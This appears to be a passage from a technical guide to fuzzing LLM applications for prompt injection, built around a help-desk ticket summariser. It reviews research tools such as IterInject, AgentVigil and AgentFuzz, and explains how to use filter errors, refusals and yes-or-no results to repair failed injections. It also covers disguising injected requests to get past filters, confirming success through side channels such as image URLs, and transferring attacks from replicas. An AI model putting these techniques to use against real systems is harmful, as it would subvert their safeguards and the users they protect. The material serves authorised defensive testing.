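A trained generator still needs good seeds. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports some difficulty reproducing the results of AutoInject, whose published examples are gibberish strings. Hand-written injections in ordinary language succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets. The researchers therefore showed their own trained generator four examples at a time from a hand-written pool of 16. In AutoInject, too, one nonsense word kept recurring in successful inputs, and Chen and colleagues trace it to the examples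 in the generator's prompt.

### What training costs

| Tool | Generator | Queries to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | GPT-3.5 Turbo, untrained | Up to 150,000 per goal | Ranked inputs for 150 protections |
| AutoInject | 1.5-billion-parameter model | Up to 260 per pair of user task and injected task | An input for that pair |
| RL-Hammer | Trained on 114 tasks in Chen and colleagues' test | 3,900 in the same test | A generator for new tasks |
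| PISmith | 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 examples | Fewer in total than search methods, by its own account | A generator for new tasks |

PromptFuzz's budget works out at 1,000 queries per protection, almost four times AutoInject's limit for one pair, but the targets and goals differ too much for this to show which is more efficient. Testing all 949 pairs in AgentDojo could take AutoInject up to 246,740 queries. Each of its inputs also needs a call to the second model, and training needs suitable hardware. The figures for RL-Hammer, an earlier trained generator, come from a rival's test.

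PISmith saves work when its generator is reused across many cases, because most of the work goes into training it once. A search method starts again for every new case. Someone testing a single template might not save enough work to justify the training. For the summariser, it makes sense to run an ordinary search first and consider training only if the search finds little or the organisation has many templates to test.

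A trained generator may also stop working when developers change models. Chen and colleagues optimised inputs on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models with the same injected task. The inputs succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Low success after a model change could mean that the new model is more resistant or that the old inputs no longer suit it. A new search on the new model would help to tell which.

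## Using error messages and refusals to repair failed inputs

PromptFuzz gives a failed input a lower score and ignores why it failed. TEFuzz used the reason for a failure by matching a template engine's error messages to repair rules. An LLM application's signals are less exact, but many of them show how far a ticket got before something stopped it.

A customer would see few of these signals. The fuzzer can still use them, because a customer could write the same ticket without them, though probably after more attempts. The mutator model should receive the outcome but not the rendered prompt, because the prompt contains the delimiter and the canary.

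### How far the ticket got

The template engine raises a rendering error before the model runs. The error often means that the engine tried to execute part of the ticket, so the tester should investigate it as a possible fault before removing the characters that caused it.

An input filter's error shows that the ticket resembled something the filter looks for. The model never received the ticket, so the tester has learned nothing about how the model would respond.

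Output-format errors come from the code that reads the model's answer. If the summariser had to return its summary in a named field and the model put the marker outside that field, the code would reject the answer, but the raw text in the log would show that the model had followed the instruction in the ticket. In an agent, a tool exception can provide similar evidence when the model calls the tool specified in the injected text but gets an argument wrong.

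A model may refuse because of something other than the injected request. A partially compliant model follows only some of the ticket's instructions, such as printing both parts of a split marker without joining them correctly.

An ordinary summary is the least informative result. The model may have ignored the request, a length limit may have cut it off, or the ticket may never have reached the slot, as happened with most attacks in the benchmark Shaw audited. The rendered prompt in the log shows whether the request was included.

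### One provider's filter errors

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents what Azure OpenAI, a hosted model service, returns when its filter acts or fails to act.

| Event | HTTP status | Evidence in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the prompt | 400 (error) | Error code `content_filter` |
| Filter blocks the answer | 200 (normal) | Finish reason `content_filter`, usually with no text |
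| Filter doesn't run | 200 (normal) | The answer, with `content_filter_error` in the filter results |
| Filter runs and blocks nothing | 200 (normal) | Finish reason `stop` or `length` |

A fuzzer that reads only the status code would treat the last three events alike. This matters most when the filter doesn't run, because the service then answers without filtering. If V5, the summariser variant with an input filter, used this service, a marker in such an answer would look like a filter bypass. The tester should rerun the ticket and report that the application keeps working when its filter is down.

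Streaming creates another problem for the oracle because the service sends the answer in pieces and stops when the filter detects something. The user may already have received the canary by then, so the oracle has to check every piece that was sent.

The error's wording can mislead too. In Microsoft's example of a blocked prompt, the message is "The response was filtered", and only a separate field shows that the prompt was the problem. Some errors also contain a nested result for each content category, which is more useful to a fuzzer than the message.

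For prompt injection, Microsoft reports attacks in the user's prompt separately from indirect attacks in documents. Each result has separate "detected" and "filtered" flags. In annotate mode, the filter reports an attack without blocking it, so the tester gets both the filter's result and the model's response from one call. However, the indirect-attack check covers only text the developer has tagged as a document. If the summariser inserted a ticket without those tags, a clean result would mean only that the check hadn't examined the ticket.

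### From signal to change

| Signal | Probable cause | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering error | The engine interpreted part of the ticket as template code | Find the responsible character and report the fault, then continue without that character |
| Input filter error | The wording resembles a known injection | Reword the request or put it in a more ordinary ticket |
| Output-format error | The model followed the ticket but broke the required format | Ask for the marker inside that format |
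| Output filter error | The answer contained something the filter blocks | Record what the model did, then try another harmless marker to see whether its form triggered the filter |
| Tool exception | The model chose the tool but had a missing or invalid argument | Supply the missing detail |
| Refusal | The model objected to the wording, the goal or other content | Change one of these at a time |
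| Partial compliance | The request was too complicated or conflicted with the main task | Simplify the request or fit it to the task |
| Ordinary answer | The request never arrived, or the model ignored it | Check the rendered prompt, then connect the request to the task or change the seed |

An error message or refusal points to only a probable cause of failure, so each change to the input also tests whether that cause is right. If a tester rewords the request and changes its goal in the same round, a success won't show which change worked.

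### Two rounds with one ticket

Suppose a ticket complains about a late refund and then openly asks the model to join the two parts of the marker. V5's filter blocks it as an attack. The tester sends the same ticket to V1, which has no filter, and gets an ordinary summary. The filter's error therefore revealed only one of the ticket's two problems, since the model doesn't follow the request even when no filter blocks it.

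In the first round, the mutator replaces the overt command with a request that is part of the complaint. The filter now lets the ticket through, and the model correctly reports in its summary that the customer wants two codes joined, instead of joining them.

In the second round, the complaint stays the same, but the ticket now presents the joined string as something the summary needs to include. The complete marker then appears.

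Before counting this as a bypass, the tester has to check whether the ticket still contains an instruction that the template forbids the model to follow. Repeated repair can turn an injection into legitimate information, much as rewording removed the harmful intent from many of the prompts that Moshood and colleagues checked. For example, if the ticket now presents the marker as an order number written in two parts, a summary that joins them may simply be accurate. If the forbidden instruction remains, the tester can confirm the result with fresh runs. The first-round ticket needs the same number of runs, because the second version may have succeeded only by chance.

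### How IterInject revises an input

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AutoInject's, automates this kind of repair for LLM agents. It inserts injected text into data the agent will read, runs the agent, and gives the result one of four labels.

| Label | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent did everything the text asked | 3 |
| Partial | The agent did some of it | 2 |
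| Detected | The agent did none of it, and its answer contains words typical of a refusal | 1 |
| Ignored | The agent did none of it, and its answer contains no such words | 0 |

A rule-based program chooses the label and explains it, for example by listing the steps the agent completed or the refusal words it used. A language model then receives the current text, the label, the explanation, part of the agent's answer, and the earlier versions with their results. It analyzes why the last attempt failed and writes a new version. In the AgentDojo experiments, IterInject stopped after seven versions, or after three without a better label. It allowed two more if any version had scored at least 1.

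IterInject also uses these values to decide which seeds to try first on the next task. A seed's score for a task is the average value of its versions. If the first version is ignored and the second succeeds, the seed scores 1.5, while an immediate success scores 3. IterInject adds up each seed's scores across tasks. It gives untried seeds the average score of the tried ones so that they don't fall permanently to the bottom of the ranking.

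IterInject can also create new seeds from the commonest kind of failure in a batch.

| Results in the batch | Best value | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one partial success | Any | Combine fragments of the failed seeds |
| Mostly detected | 1 or more | Hide the best text in more ordinary material |
| Mostly detected | Below 1 | Use a completely different disguise |
| Mostly ignored | 1 or more | Make the best text more persuasive |
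| Mostly ignored | Below 1 | Repeat the request in different forms |

The third row can never apply. A detected result has a value of 1, so a batch of mostly detected results can't have a best value below 1. Anyone who reuses these rules needs another trigger for changing the disguise, such as several detected batches in a row.

There is also little evidence that the new seeds help. On AgentDojo, IterInject found 190 successes after the first version of a text, and Chen and colleagues attribute all of them to the ten initial disguises. Their ablation, which removes parts of the method to measure their effect, doesn't test seed creation separately.

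### IterInject against AgentVigil

Chen and colleagues compared IterInject with AgentVigil on 510 AgentDojo cases. AgentVigil combines tree search with general-purpose mutators. Both tools started from AgentDojo's hand-written prompts.

| Target model | Hand-written prompts | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
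| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% |

Across the four models, the hand-written prompts succeeded in 443 of 2,040 cases. IterInject's 190 later successes bring its total to 633. AgentVigil's percentages correspond to 559 successes, 116 more than the hand-written prompts. Most of IterInject's advantage over AgentVigil comes from DeepSeek, where it succeeded in 44 more cases. AgentVigil leads on GLM by four cases, which is too few to matter when each result comes from a single run.

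The comparison can't show that richer feedback caused the difference. IterInject had ten curated disguises, while AgentVigil shortened, expanded, rephrased and combined texts. IterInject may also have had many more attempts. If its limit of seven versions applies to each disguise, as the published algorithm implies, a failed case could take up to 70 runs of the agent, compared with a maximum of 21 for AgentVigil, which had seven rounds of three mutations. AgentVigil's code wasn't public, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version, which may perform differently from the original. With AgentDojo's optional defences switched on, IterInject's lead on DeepSeek was at most one percentage point.

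A fairer test would give the same tool the same seeds and number of runs, but replace the labels and explanations with a plain "succeeded" or "failed".

### What seeds, revision and history contributed

The ablation used a different benchmark, InjectAgent, with Qwen3.5-27B as the target. The direct-harm tasks require the agent to take one harmful action. In the data-theft tasks, the agent must extract private information and then send it to the attacker.

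| Version | Direct harm | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0% | 6.3% |
| Revision alone | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Seeds alone | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Seeds and revision | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Seeds, revision and full history | 69.2% | 60.2% |

Seeds and revision together achieved much more on direct harm than 42.5%, the sum of their separate results. Revision seems to work best on a text that already has a plausible disguise. But some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since every revision is another chance to succeed.

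Adding the full history produced 33 more successes in 128 data-theft cases, but only three more in 120 direct-harm cases. A record of which step worked earlier is probably more useful when a task has two steps. The data-theft gain is the paper's best evidence for detailed feedback, but the history also includes the earlier texts, so the model may have learned as much from their wording as from the labels.

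Results can depend heavily on what counts as full success. For MiniMax-M2.7 on InjectAgent, the main results count an attack as successful only if the agent sends the stolen data, which corresponds to 111 successes in 248 cases. An appendix table gives 150, which matches a count that also includes cases where the agent only extracted the data. The summariser's tester should therefore decide before the campaign whether a wrongly joined marker counts as partial or full success.

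IterInject's values also depend on the assumption that a partial success is closer to full success than a failure is. Chen and colleagues studied 90 cases inside Qwen3.5-27B and found mixed evidence for this. The model was less certain about its next token in the partial cases, which suggests they were near a boundary. But when the researchers increased the model's attention to the injected text, the partial cases were no easier to change than the failed ones. The strongest increase changed the agent's tool calls in 12 of 30 partial cases and 15 of 32 failed ones, and the weakest changed them in 1 partial case and 5 failed ones.

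### Printing a string in Claude Code

Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with MiniMax-M2.1 as its model and automatic approval for every tool call. IterInject succeeded on five of nine targets, compared with one for the plain instructions. It tried 39 seeds on each target, with up to ten versions of each seed, and the test counted a target as a success if any attempt worked. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would work.

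The easiest target was to make the agent print a fixed string, much like the summariser's marker, and 33 of the 39 seeds succeeded. On the other eight targets, only 13 of the 312 seed-target combinations succeeded, and none changed a file permanently. A marker is therefore a sensitive test of whether a model follows injected instructions, but a poor guide to whether the model would do something more serious.

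### Measuring distance in the source code

AgentFuzz, the tool by Liu and colleagues, measures progress towards a dangerous function call by examining the application's source code. It traces each dangerous call back through the functions that lead to it. A language model infers from the functions' names what the component does and writes a seed prompt for it. While the agent runs, AgentFuzz records which functions it executes and gives the seed a score:

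F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 / x − P.

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the executed functions match the route to the dangerous call. The distance x is the length of the shortest path from any executed function to that call. P is a penalty that prevents the fuzzer from staying with one seed. It equals 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has chosen the seed, plus 0.1 for each time it has chosen the seed's route.

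Suppose the rating S is 8, the distance x is 4, and AgentFuzz has chosen the seed twice and its route five times. The score is 4 + 0.125 − 0.9, or about 3.2. Even at a distance of 1, the distance term would be only 0.5, while the rating can contribute up to 5, so distance acts mainly as a tie-breaker.

AgentFuzz then chooses a mutator based on how the prompt failed. If the agent chose the wrong component, the first mutator rewords the request to match the right component. If the agent chose the right component but the code rejected its argument, AgentFuzz finds the first condition that the argument failed. A constraint solver calculates a value that would satisfy the condition, and the second mutator puts this value into the part of the prompt that produced the argument. This is much closer to TEFuzz's repair than anything a tester can do with a refusal, because the code shows exactly why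 the input failed.

Manual review confirmed all 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz reported. Liu and colleagues then disabled one part at a time.

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full AgentFuzz | 34 |
| Random choice of seeds | 26 |
| Distance without the model's rating | 27 |
| Initial seeds with no mutation | 25 |
| Generic seeds instead of generated ones | 19 |

Distance alone performed barely better than random choice. The initial seeds found 25 vulnerabilities without any repair, and replacing them caused the largest loss. Seeds also contributed more than revision in IterInject's ablation, so a tester with limited time should probably write seeds that suit the application before building an elaborate repair system.

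The search took about 69 hours, with a limit of five minutes for each of 828 dangerous calls. Its oracle checked whether a harmless test command reached the call. When the researchers replaced these commands with harmful ones, 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities needed additional injection techniques before the model would comply. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so this result may not hold for newer models, although the vulnerabilities were in the applications' own code.

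*Autonomy Comes with Costs* uses a similar approach to find prompts that make agents exhaust their resources. Its tool, AgentDoS, found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities affecting 16 of 20 open-source agents. The ticket summariser makes no dangerous calls, so it has no comparable distance to measure, but the last stage a ticket reached is a rough substitute.

### Invented explanations

A model generates its reason for refusing in the same way as any other text, so the stated reason may not be what caused the refusal. A model might cite a company policy that doesn't exist, and a fuzzer that relied on this reason would waste test runs avoiding violations of that policy. Testers can check their own application's template for the policy. They can also remove whatever the model objected to and leave the rest of the ticket unchanged. If refusals continue at the same rate, the explanation was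 probably wrong or incomplete. A literature search found no measurement of how often refusals of injected text give false reasons.

IterInject's rule-based explanations can also be wrong. Its refusal words include "cannot" and "sorry", so if an accurate summary says that a customer "cannot" log in, the rules would label the injection as detected. The next revision would then try to hide a request that the model had simply ignored. For the summariser, the tester should look for refusal words only where the model describes its own behaviour, or ask a judge whether the answer declines the task.

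### Errors with the wrong cause

A filter can block a harmless prompt. *Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a search for a gas detection tube used in workplace safety. The service blocked the search under a category related to physical harm, possibly because the product's name contained a chemical term. If a ticket about such a product also contained an injection, a fuzzer might keep rewording the injection when the product name was the problem. Sending the ticket without the injection would reveal this.

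The trigger may also be outside the user's text. *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a log from May 2025 in which Azure's filter reported a jailbreak after an ordinary question in Polish about credit risk. The question went through a system that adds retrieved documents to the prompt, so the filter may have reacted to one of those documents or to the template. For the summariser, the ordinary tickets used as controls will show whether V5's filter blocks harmless text.

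In the Claude Code experiment, IterInject stopped each run after 120 seconds and counted a timeout as "ignored". But an agent may time out because it has started to follow the injected text, or because the provider is slow. A fuzzer should retry connection failures without changing the ticket, and label other timeouts separately from ordinary answers.

### Refusals with several causes

The same short apology can come from the model, a filter that replaces the model's answer, or application code that handles errors. The log should record which one produced it. If the model refused, the trigger could be the injected instruction's goal, the wording used to disguise it, or the customer's own complaint.

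Four versions of the ticket can help to separate the goal from the disguise.

| | Request for the marker | No request |
|---|---|---|
| With the disguise | The original ticket | Tests the disguise alone |
| Without the disguise | Tests the request alone | An ordinary ticket |

If the model refuses both tickets with the disguise but neither ticket without it, the disguise is the likely cause. If it refuses only the original, the combination is the cause. Each version needs several runs.

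### Failures with no particular cause

A ticket that works only some of the time can fail without any change in its wording. If a fuzzer asks a model to explain every failure, the model will explain these failures too, and the fuzzer may rewrite a good ticket as a result.

Chance can also make a repair look successful. If a ticket works in one run out of five, sending it seven times unchanged gives a 79% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁷). Seven revisions that had no effect would give the same chance. To check whether the feedback helps, the tester can resend some failed tickets unchanged, using the same number of queries, and compare the results.

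## Testing when the target gives vague or no feedback

To repair a failed ticket, a tester needs some sign of why it failed, but outside testers often get none. The help desk's customer, for example, never sees the summary, because it goes to staff.

### From one error message to no reply

Missing feedback takes three forms, and each removes different steps of the procedure.

| What the tester sees | Example | Steps that still work | Steps lost |
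|---|---|---|---|
| One generic message for every failure | "We couldn't process your ticket", whatever stopped it | Judging, ranking seeds, confirming findings | Matching a failure to a repair |
| Only success or failure | A colleague reports whether the marker appeared | Ranking seeds, confirming findings | Repair, and checking the oracle by reading outputs |
| No visible response | An automatic acknowledgement sent before the model runs | Writing and sending inputs | Judging, and every step that depends on it |

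A tester can still distinguish a generic message from an ordinary answer, so they can tell a blocked ticket from one the model ignored. With no visible response, the fuzzer can generate inputs but can't tell which ones work. An outsider can't run the rendering check in any of these cases because it requires the application's code.

### What a yes-or-no result is worth

Information theory measures how much a result tells the person who receives it. If an input succeeds with probability p, a yes-or-no result carries on average

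H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 2%, a success-or-failure result carries an average of 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14 bits of information. The figure is low because the tester expects a failure and nearly always gets one. Four equally likely labels would carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, about 14 times as much. Real labels carry less because they are not equally common and are sometimes wrong.

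A success rate of 2% is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Finding one success at such rates takes fairly few tries. A hundred independent tries at a 2% success rate give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a hundred at 0.5% give a 39% chance.

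Finding out which of two inputs is better costs much more. Suppose one ticket works 5% of the time and another 10%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of runs needed for each ticket is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With these rates, n is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430, so comparing two tickets takes about 860 calls. A fuzzer has to rank dozens of seeds, and with only yes-or-no results, most of its early rankings are guesses. According to *NeuronFuzz*, the problem is worse on strongly aligned models, where many mutated prompts get the same failure label.

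### Experiments that add or remove feedback

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested how the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the attacker can see. They used seven models from 2024 and 2025 and three kinds of attack, including system prompt extraction. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the model also returned token probabilities, and a few dozen when its reasoning was visible.

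The extra information helped only methods that adapted to it, for which doubling the information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. More information made little or no difference to a method that just kept paraphrasing. A tester whose fuzzer ignores failures therefore loses little when the application hides them.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a lower limit on the number of queries, log₂(1/ε) / I, where ε is the acceptable chance of error and I is the information per query in bits. The limit can't be right for a yes-or-no secret. A reply that fully revealed the secret would carry one bit, so one query would be enough, but the formula gives a minimum of more than four for a 5% error. The formula is safer to use as a rule of thumb that fits their measurements. Their least informative condition also included the model's full answer, which contains far more information than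 a generic error message, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of hiding errors.

*CoER* (2026) comes closer. It tests a trained attacker model against an agent, with at most three injections per case. With full feedback against Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker succeeded in 460 of 1,187 cases, or 38.8%. Without the record of the agent's actions and of its own earlier attempts, it succeeded in 351, or 29.6%. The drop is too large to be chance, but the attacker still succeeded about three-quarters as often. An attacker trained with feedback may depend on it more than one designed to work without it, and three attempts leave little opportunity to learn from failures.

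### A fuzzer built for yes-or-no results

Wang and colleagues designed AgentVigil, published in May 2025, for an attacker who learns only whether an attack on an agent succeeded. For instance, an attacker who wants the agent to email private data to a certain address checks that inbox. Wang and colleagues warn that fuzzing with so little information can turn into random search. AgentVigil has three features to prevent this.

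The fuzzer starts from a varied collection of injection templates taken from research, online sources and the team's own ideas. Good templates produce some successes in the first round, so the fuzzer has results to rank.

Its seed score rewards inputs that succeed where earlier ones failed:

score = successes / tasks tried + C × new successes / tasks tried,

where a new success is one on a task that no earlier input had broken, and C sets the size of the bonus. Suppose C is 1 and two seeds each face 36 tasks. One succeeds on nine, three of them new, and scores 0.33. The other succeeds on ten, none of them new, and scores 0.28. The first seed ranks higher despite having fewer successes.

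AgentVigil then chooses seeds with the UCB1 rule, using a tree that records which input each mutant came from. Its published algorithm compares all the seeds at once, whereas PromptFuzz moves down its tree layer by layer. AgentVigil uses the tree to count turns. Each new mutant adds a turn to all its ancestors, so a family that has had many turns gradually loses priority.

The bonus only works if there are several tasks. Someone testing the summariser could use complaints about refunds, deliveries and lost passwords as separate tasks. A ticket that produces the marker in the first password complaint would then get credit for it, even if its overall success rate was low.

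### AgentVigil's results

All the models in the main tests date from 2024 or are early versions of models released soon after, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparisons between methods are still useful. VWA-adv is a benchmark of agents that use websites with both text and images.

| | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's hand-written prompts | 38% | 36% |
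| AgentVigil's starting templates | 63% | 54% |
| After ten rounds of search | 71% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, the starting templates account for 25 of the 33 points gained over the hand-written prompts, and the search accounts for the other eight. The search contributed more on VWA-adv, where it also produced ten mutants per round instead of three.

These figures combine results from several inputs. Wang and colleagues selected the five highest-scoring prompts and counted a task as broken if any of them worked. For VWA-adv, their results table lists 60% for these five prompts, so the 70% probably includes successes by other inputs from the search.

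The ablation results appear only as curves, without exact values. When the hand-written prompts replaced the starting templates, progress stopped after about four rounds. When random choice replaced both the scoring and the selection rule, the search improved much more slowly. Because this test replaced both at once, it can't show whether the bonus for new successes helped by itself.

Wang and colleagues also tried the five prompts on tasks that the search hadn't used, and on other models.

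| Target model | AgentDojo: hand-written | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | VWA-adv: hand-written | VWA-adv: AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 43% | 29% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 51% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | – | – | 50% | 67% |

AgentVigil's prompts transferred well to new tasks on the same model, with success on AgentDojo falling only from 71% to 65%. Transfer to other models was unreliable. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompts did worse than the hand-written ones on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that simpler prompts work better on that model.

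Neither the comparison with VeriGrey nor the one Chen and colleagues made with IterInject tested the original AgentVigil. VeriGrey's baseline is a simpler tool inspired by AgentVigil, and it keeps every mutant whatever its result.

### Substitutes for the missing signal

A tester can check whether an injected request affects the reply by sending pairs of tickets that are identical except that one contains the request. If the ordinary ticket gets a normal reply in all ten runs and the one with the request gets the generic error in nine of ten, the request almost certainly causes the error. The tester still can't tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it. Detecting small differences in the error rate takes hundreds of runs, and the comparison is useless if both tickets get the same automatic acknowledgement.

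Repeated sampling helps when the target does reveal successes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate over five injected tasks from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, nearly every task would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have had success rates close to zero, which repetition does little to improve.

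An injection that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the test is useless if the application caches responses and an outside tester can't switch the cache off.

An outside tester can sometimes observe side effects on their own systems. If an agent can send email, the tester can inject a request for it to send a message containing only the marker to the tester's inbox. The summariser has no tools, but if the staff's page loads images from other sites, a request for an image on the tester's server could show that a URL from the ticket reached the summary. The permission for the test has to cover this, and the URL should contain no data except a marker.

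If no side effect appears, the model may still have followed the instruction, because an output filter may have removed the result. A side effect can also be a false positive, since security software that opens every link in incoming text would contact the tester's server whatever the model did. A control ticket with the same address but no instruction can reveal this.

A filter may reject a ticket faster than a model can summarise it, so response time can hint at where processing stopped. However, network delays and server load easily hide the difference.

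The remaining substitute is a replica. The tester builds a similar application, runs a full campaign on it with complete logs, and tries the best findings on the real target. Chen and colleagues, who built AutoInject, consider this the realistic case for an attacker, who can't see whether the target still completes the user's task and so has to optimise on a replica.

### How well findings transfer from a replica

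None of these studies copied a specific product's template and measured how many findings from the copy also worked on the product. The available evidence covers attack transfer between models, tasks and protections.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested 630 combinations of task and injection on six models, using copies of popular websites. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) used gradients to optimise strings on one open model and tried them on the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-8B.

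| Source | Attacks found on | Tried on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The other models | 44% to 81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Korgul and colleagues | GPT-5 | The other five models | 82.5% on average |
| Korgul and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | The other five models | 39.1% on average |
| *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* | A related Llama model with a similar defence | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 63.9% |
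| *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* | Mistral and Qwen models | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% |

Attacks that defeat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but attacks that defeat a weaker model often fail on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit weaknesses common to most models.

Differences in how often the models failed explain part of the pattern in Korgul and colleagues' results. Every model faced the same 630 combinations. GPT-5 failed on 13% of them (about 82) and DeepSeek-R1 on 43% (about 271). According to the paper, DeepSeek-R1 also failed on 88.8% of the combinations that GPT-5 failed on, or about 73. Those 73 are only 27% of DeepSeek-R1's failures. The transfer rate therefore differs by direction because the same overlap is divided by different totals, which can happen without the attacks on GPT-5 having any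 special property.

That explanation doesn't cover the competition, where people wrote attacks for particular models. But only 44 of the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to another, which would inflate the transfer rates.

Some attacks fail to transfer only by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same models they had originally broken, many failed. The paper puts the rerun success rate at 50% or more for attacks on Claude and GPT models, which was about as reliable as for attacks on weaker models. A tester should first measure each finding's success rate on the replica, then run it enough times on the target. If an input works half the time on the replica, one failure on the target is very weak evidence that it doesn't transfer.

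Attacks seem to transfer more easily between tasks than between models. AgentVigil reached 65% on new tasks, and CAISI found that attacks developed in one of AgentDojo's four environments also worked in the other three. Someone building a replica should therefore put more effort into identifying the model than into copying the customers' exact complaints.

The replica's protections also matter. Wang and colleagues selected their five prompts on o3-mini without protections, then tried them with AgentDojo's defences switched on.

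| Protection added | Hand-written prompts | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 71% |
| Delimiters | 36% | 49% |
| Injection detector | 13% | 25% |
| User's instruction repeated after each tool call | 21% | 12% |

Repeating the instruction, which resembles the summariser's V4, cut AgentVigil's success rate from 71% to 12%, below that of the hand-written prompts. A replica without that repetition would have produced a misleading list of the best inputs.

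When the model is unknown, the tester can run replicas on several model families, including the most robust model available, and send a varied selection of findings to the target. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which most attacks suited only one model and one kind of harmful behaviour, but a significant minority worked much more widely. One injection text caused violations in 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, both 2024 models. A varied selection is more likely to include a text that works this widely. If none of the findings works on the target, the replica may have been wrong, so this is poor evidence that the target is secure.

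### What an owner can restore

The owner of an application can keep full logs while still showing customers the same generic message, so the owner's tests aren't limited to what customers see.

VeriGrey shows that this can take little code in an agent. A wrapper around each tool records the tool's name and arguments, runs it, and returns the result unchanged. The fuzzer then gives a seed one extra mutation for each previously unseen tool, transition between tools, or overall tool sequence it triggers.

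Zhang and colleagues measured the value of this record with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, allowing up to 100 runs of the agent for each user task. VeriGrey completed 70.7% of the injected tasks at least once with the feedback and 59.6% without it. The loss was largest on hard tasks, where success fell from 43.3% to 21.6%. Hard tasks usually take several steps, so a record of the steps completed gives the fuzzer more information than a final failure does. The marker is a one-step goal, so a campaign that uses it would probably gain less from the record.

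An outside tester can't add such a wrapper but can ask the owner for logs, preferably before signing the contract, since a few log fields may save thousands of queries. If the owner refuses, the report should state what the tester could see, because a failed search without feedback is weaker evidence that the template resists injection than a failed search with full logs.

An owner may still want to run part of a campaign blind, to estimate how hard the search would be for a real attacker. The tester can use the same fuzzer and seeds with the logs and then with only what a customer sees, and compare the number of queries before the first confirmed bypass. Each version should be run several times.

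### Do vague errors protect an application?

Hiding the reason for a failure makes a working injection harder to find, but it doesn't make the injection less effective. A ticket that makes the summariser print the marker in 30% of runs will do so whether or not earlier failures produced informative errors. An attacker who found the ticket on a replica, or copied it from someone else, didn't need the target's errors.

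Experiments that removed feedback suggest that it has a moderate effect on attack success. CoER's attacker kept about three-quarters of its successes and VeriGrey kept about five-sixths. AgentVigil reached a 71% success rate on an older model using only yes-or-no results. Kaneko and Baldwin found a much larger effect, but they varied whether the attacker could see token probabilities and the model's reasoning. Few applications show these to customers, and those that do have a good reason to stop.

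Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, argue that even an uninformative refusal helps an attacker. A predictable refusal is easy to recognise, so an automated judge can discard every blocked attempt and leave a short list of promising ones to check by hand. Let η be the judge's precision and K the number of attempts on this list that the attacker has time to check. The chance of finding at least one real success is at most

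1 − (1 − η)ᴷ.

If half the apparent successes on an attacker's list are real and the attacker checks ten, the chance of finding at least one real success is at most 99.9%. If only 1% are real, the chance is under 10%. Soosahabi and Namsani therefore propose replacing refusals with harmless replies that look like successes, to fill the list with false leads. In their tests against three automated jailbreak tools, including GPTFuzz, this almost eliminated verified successes.

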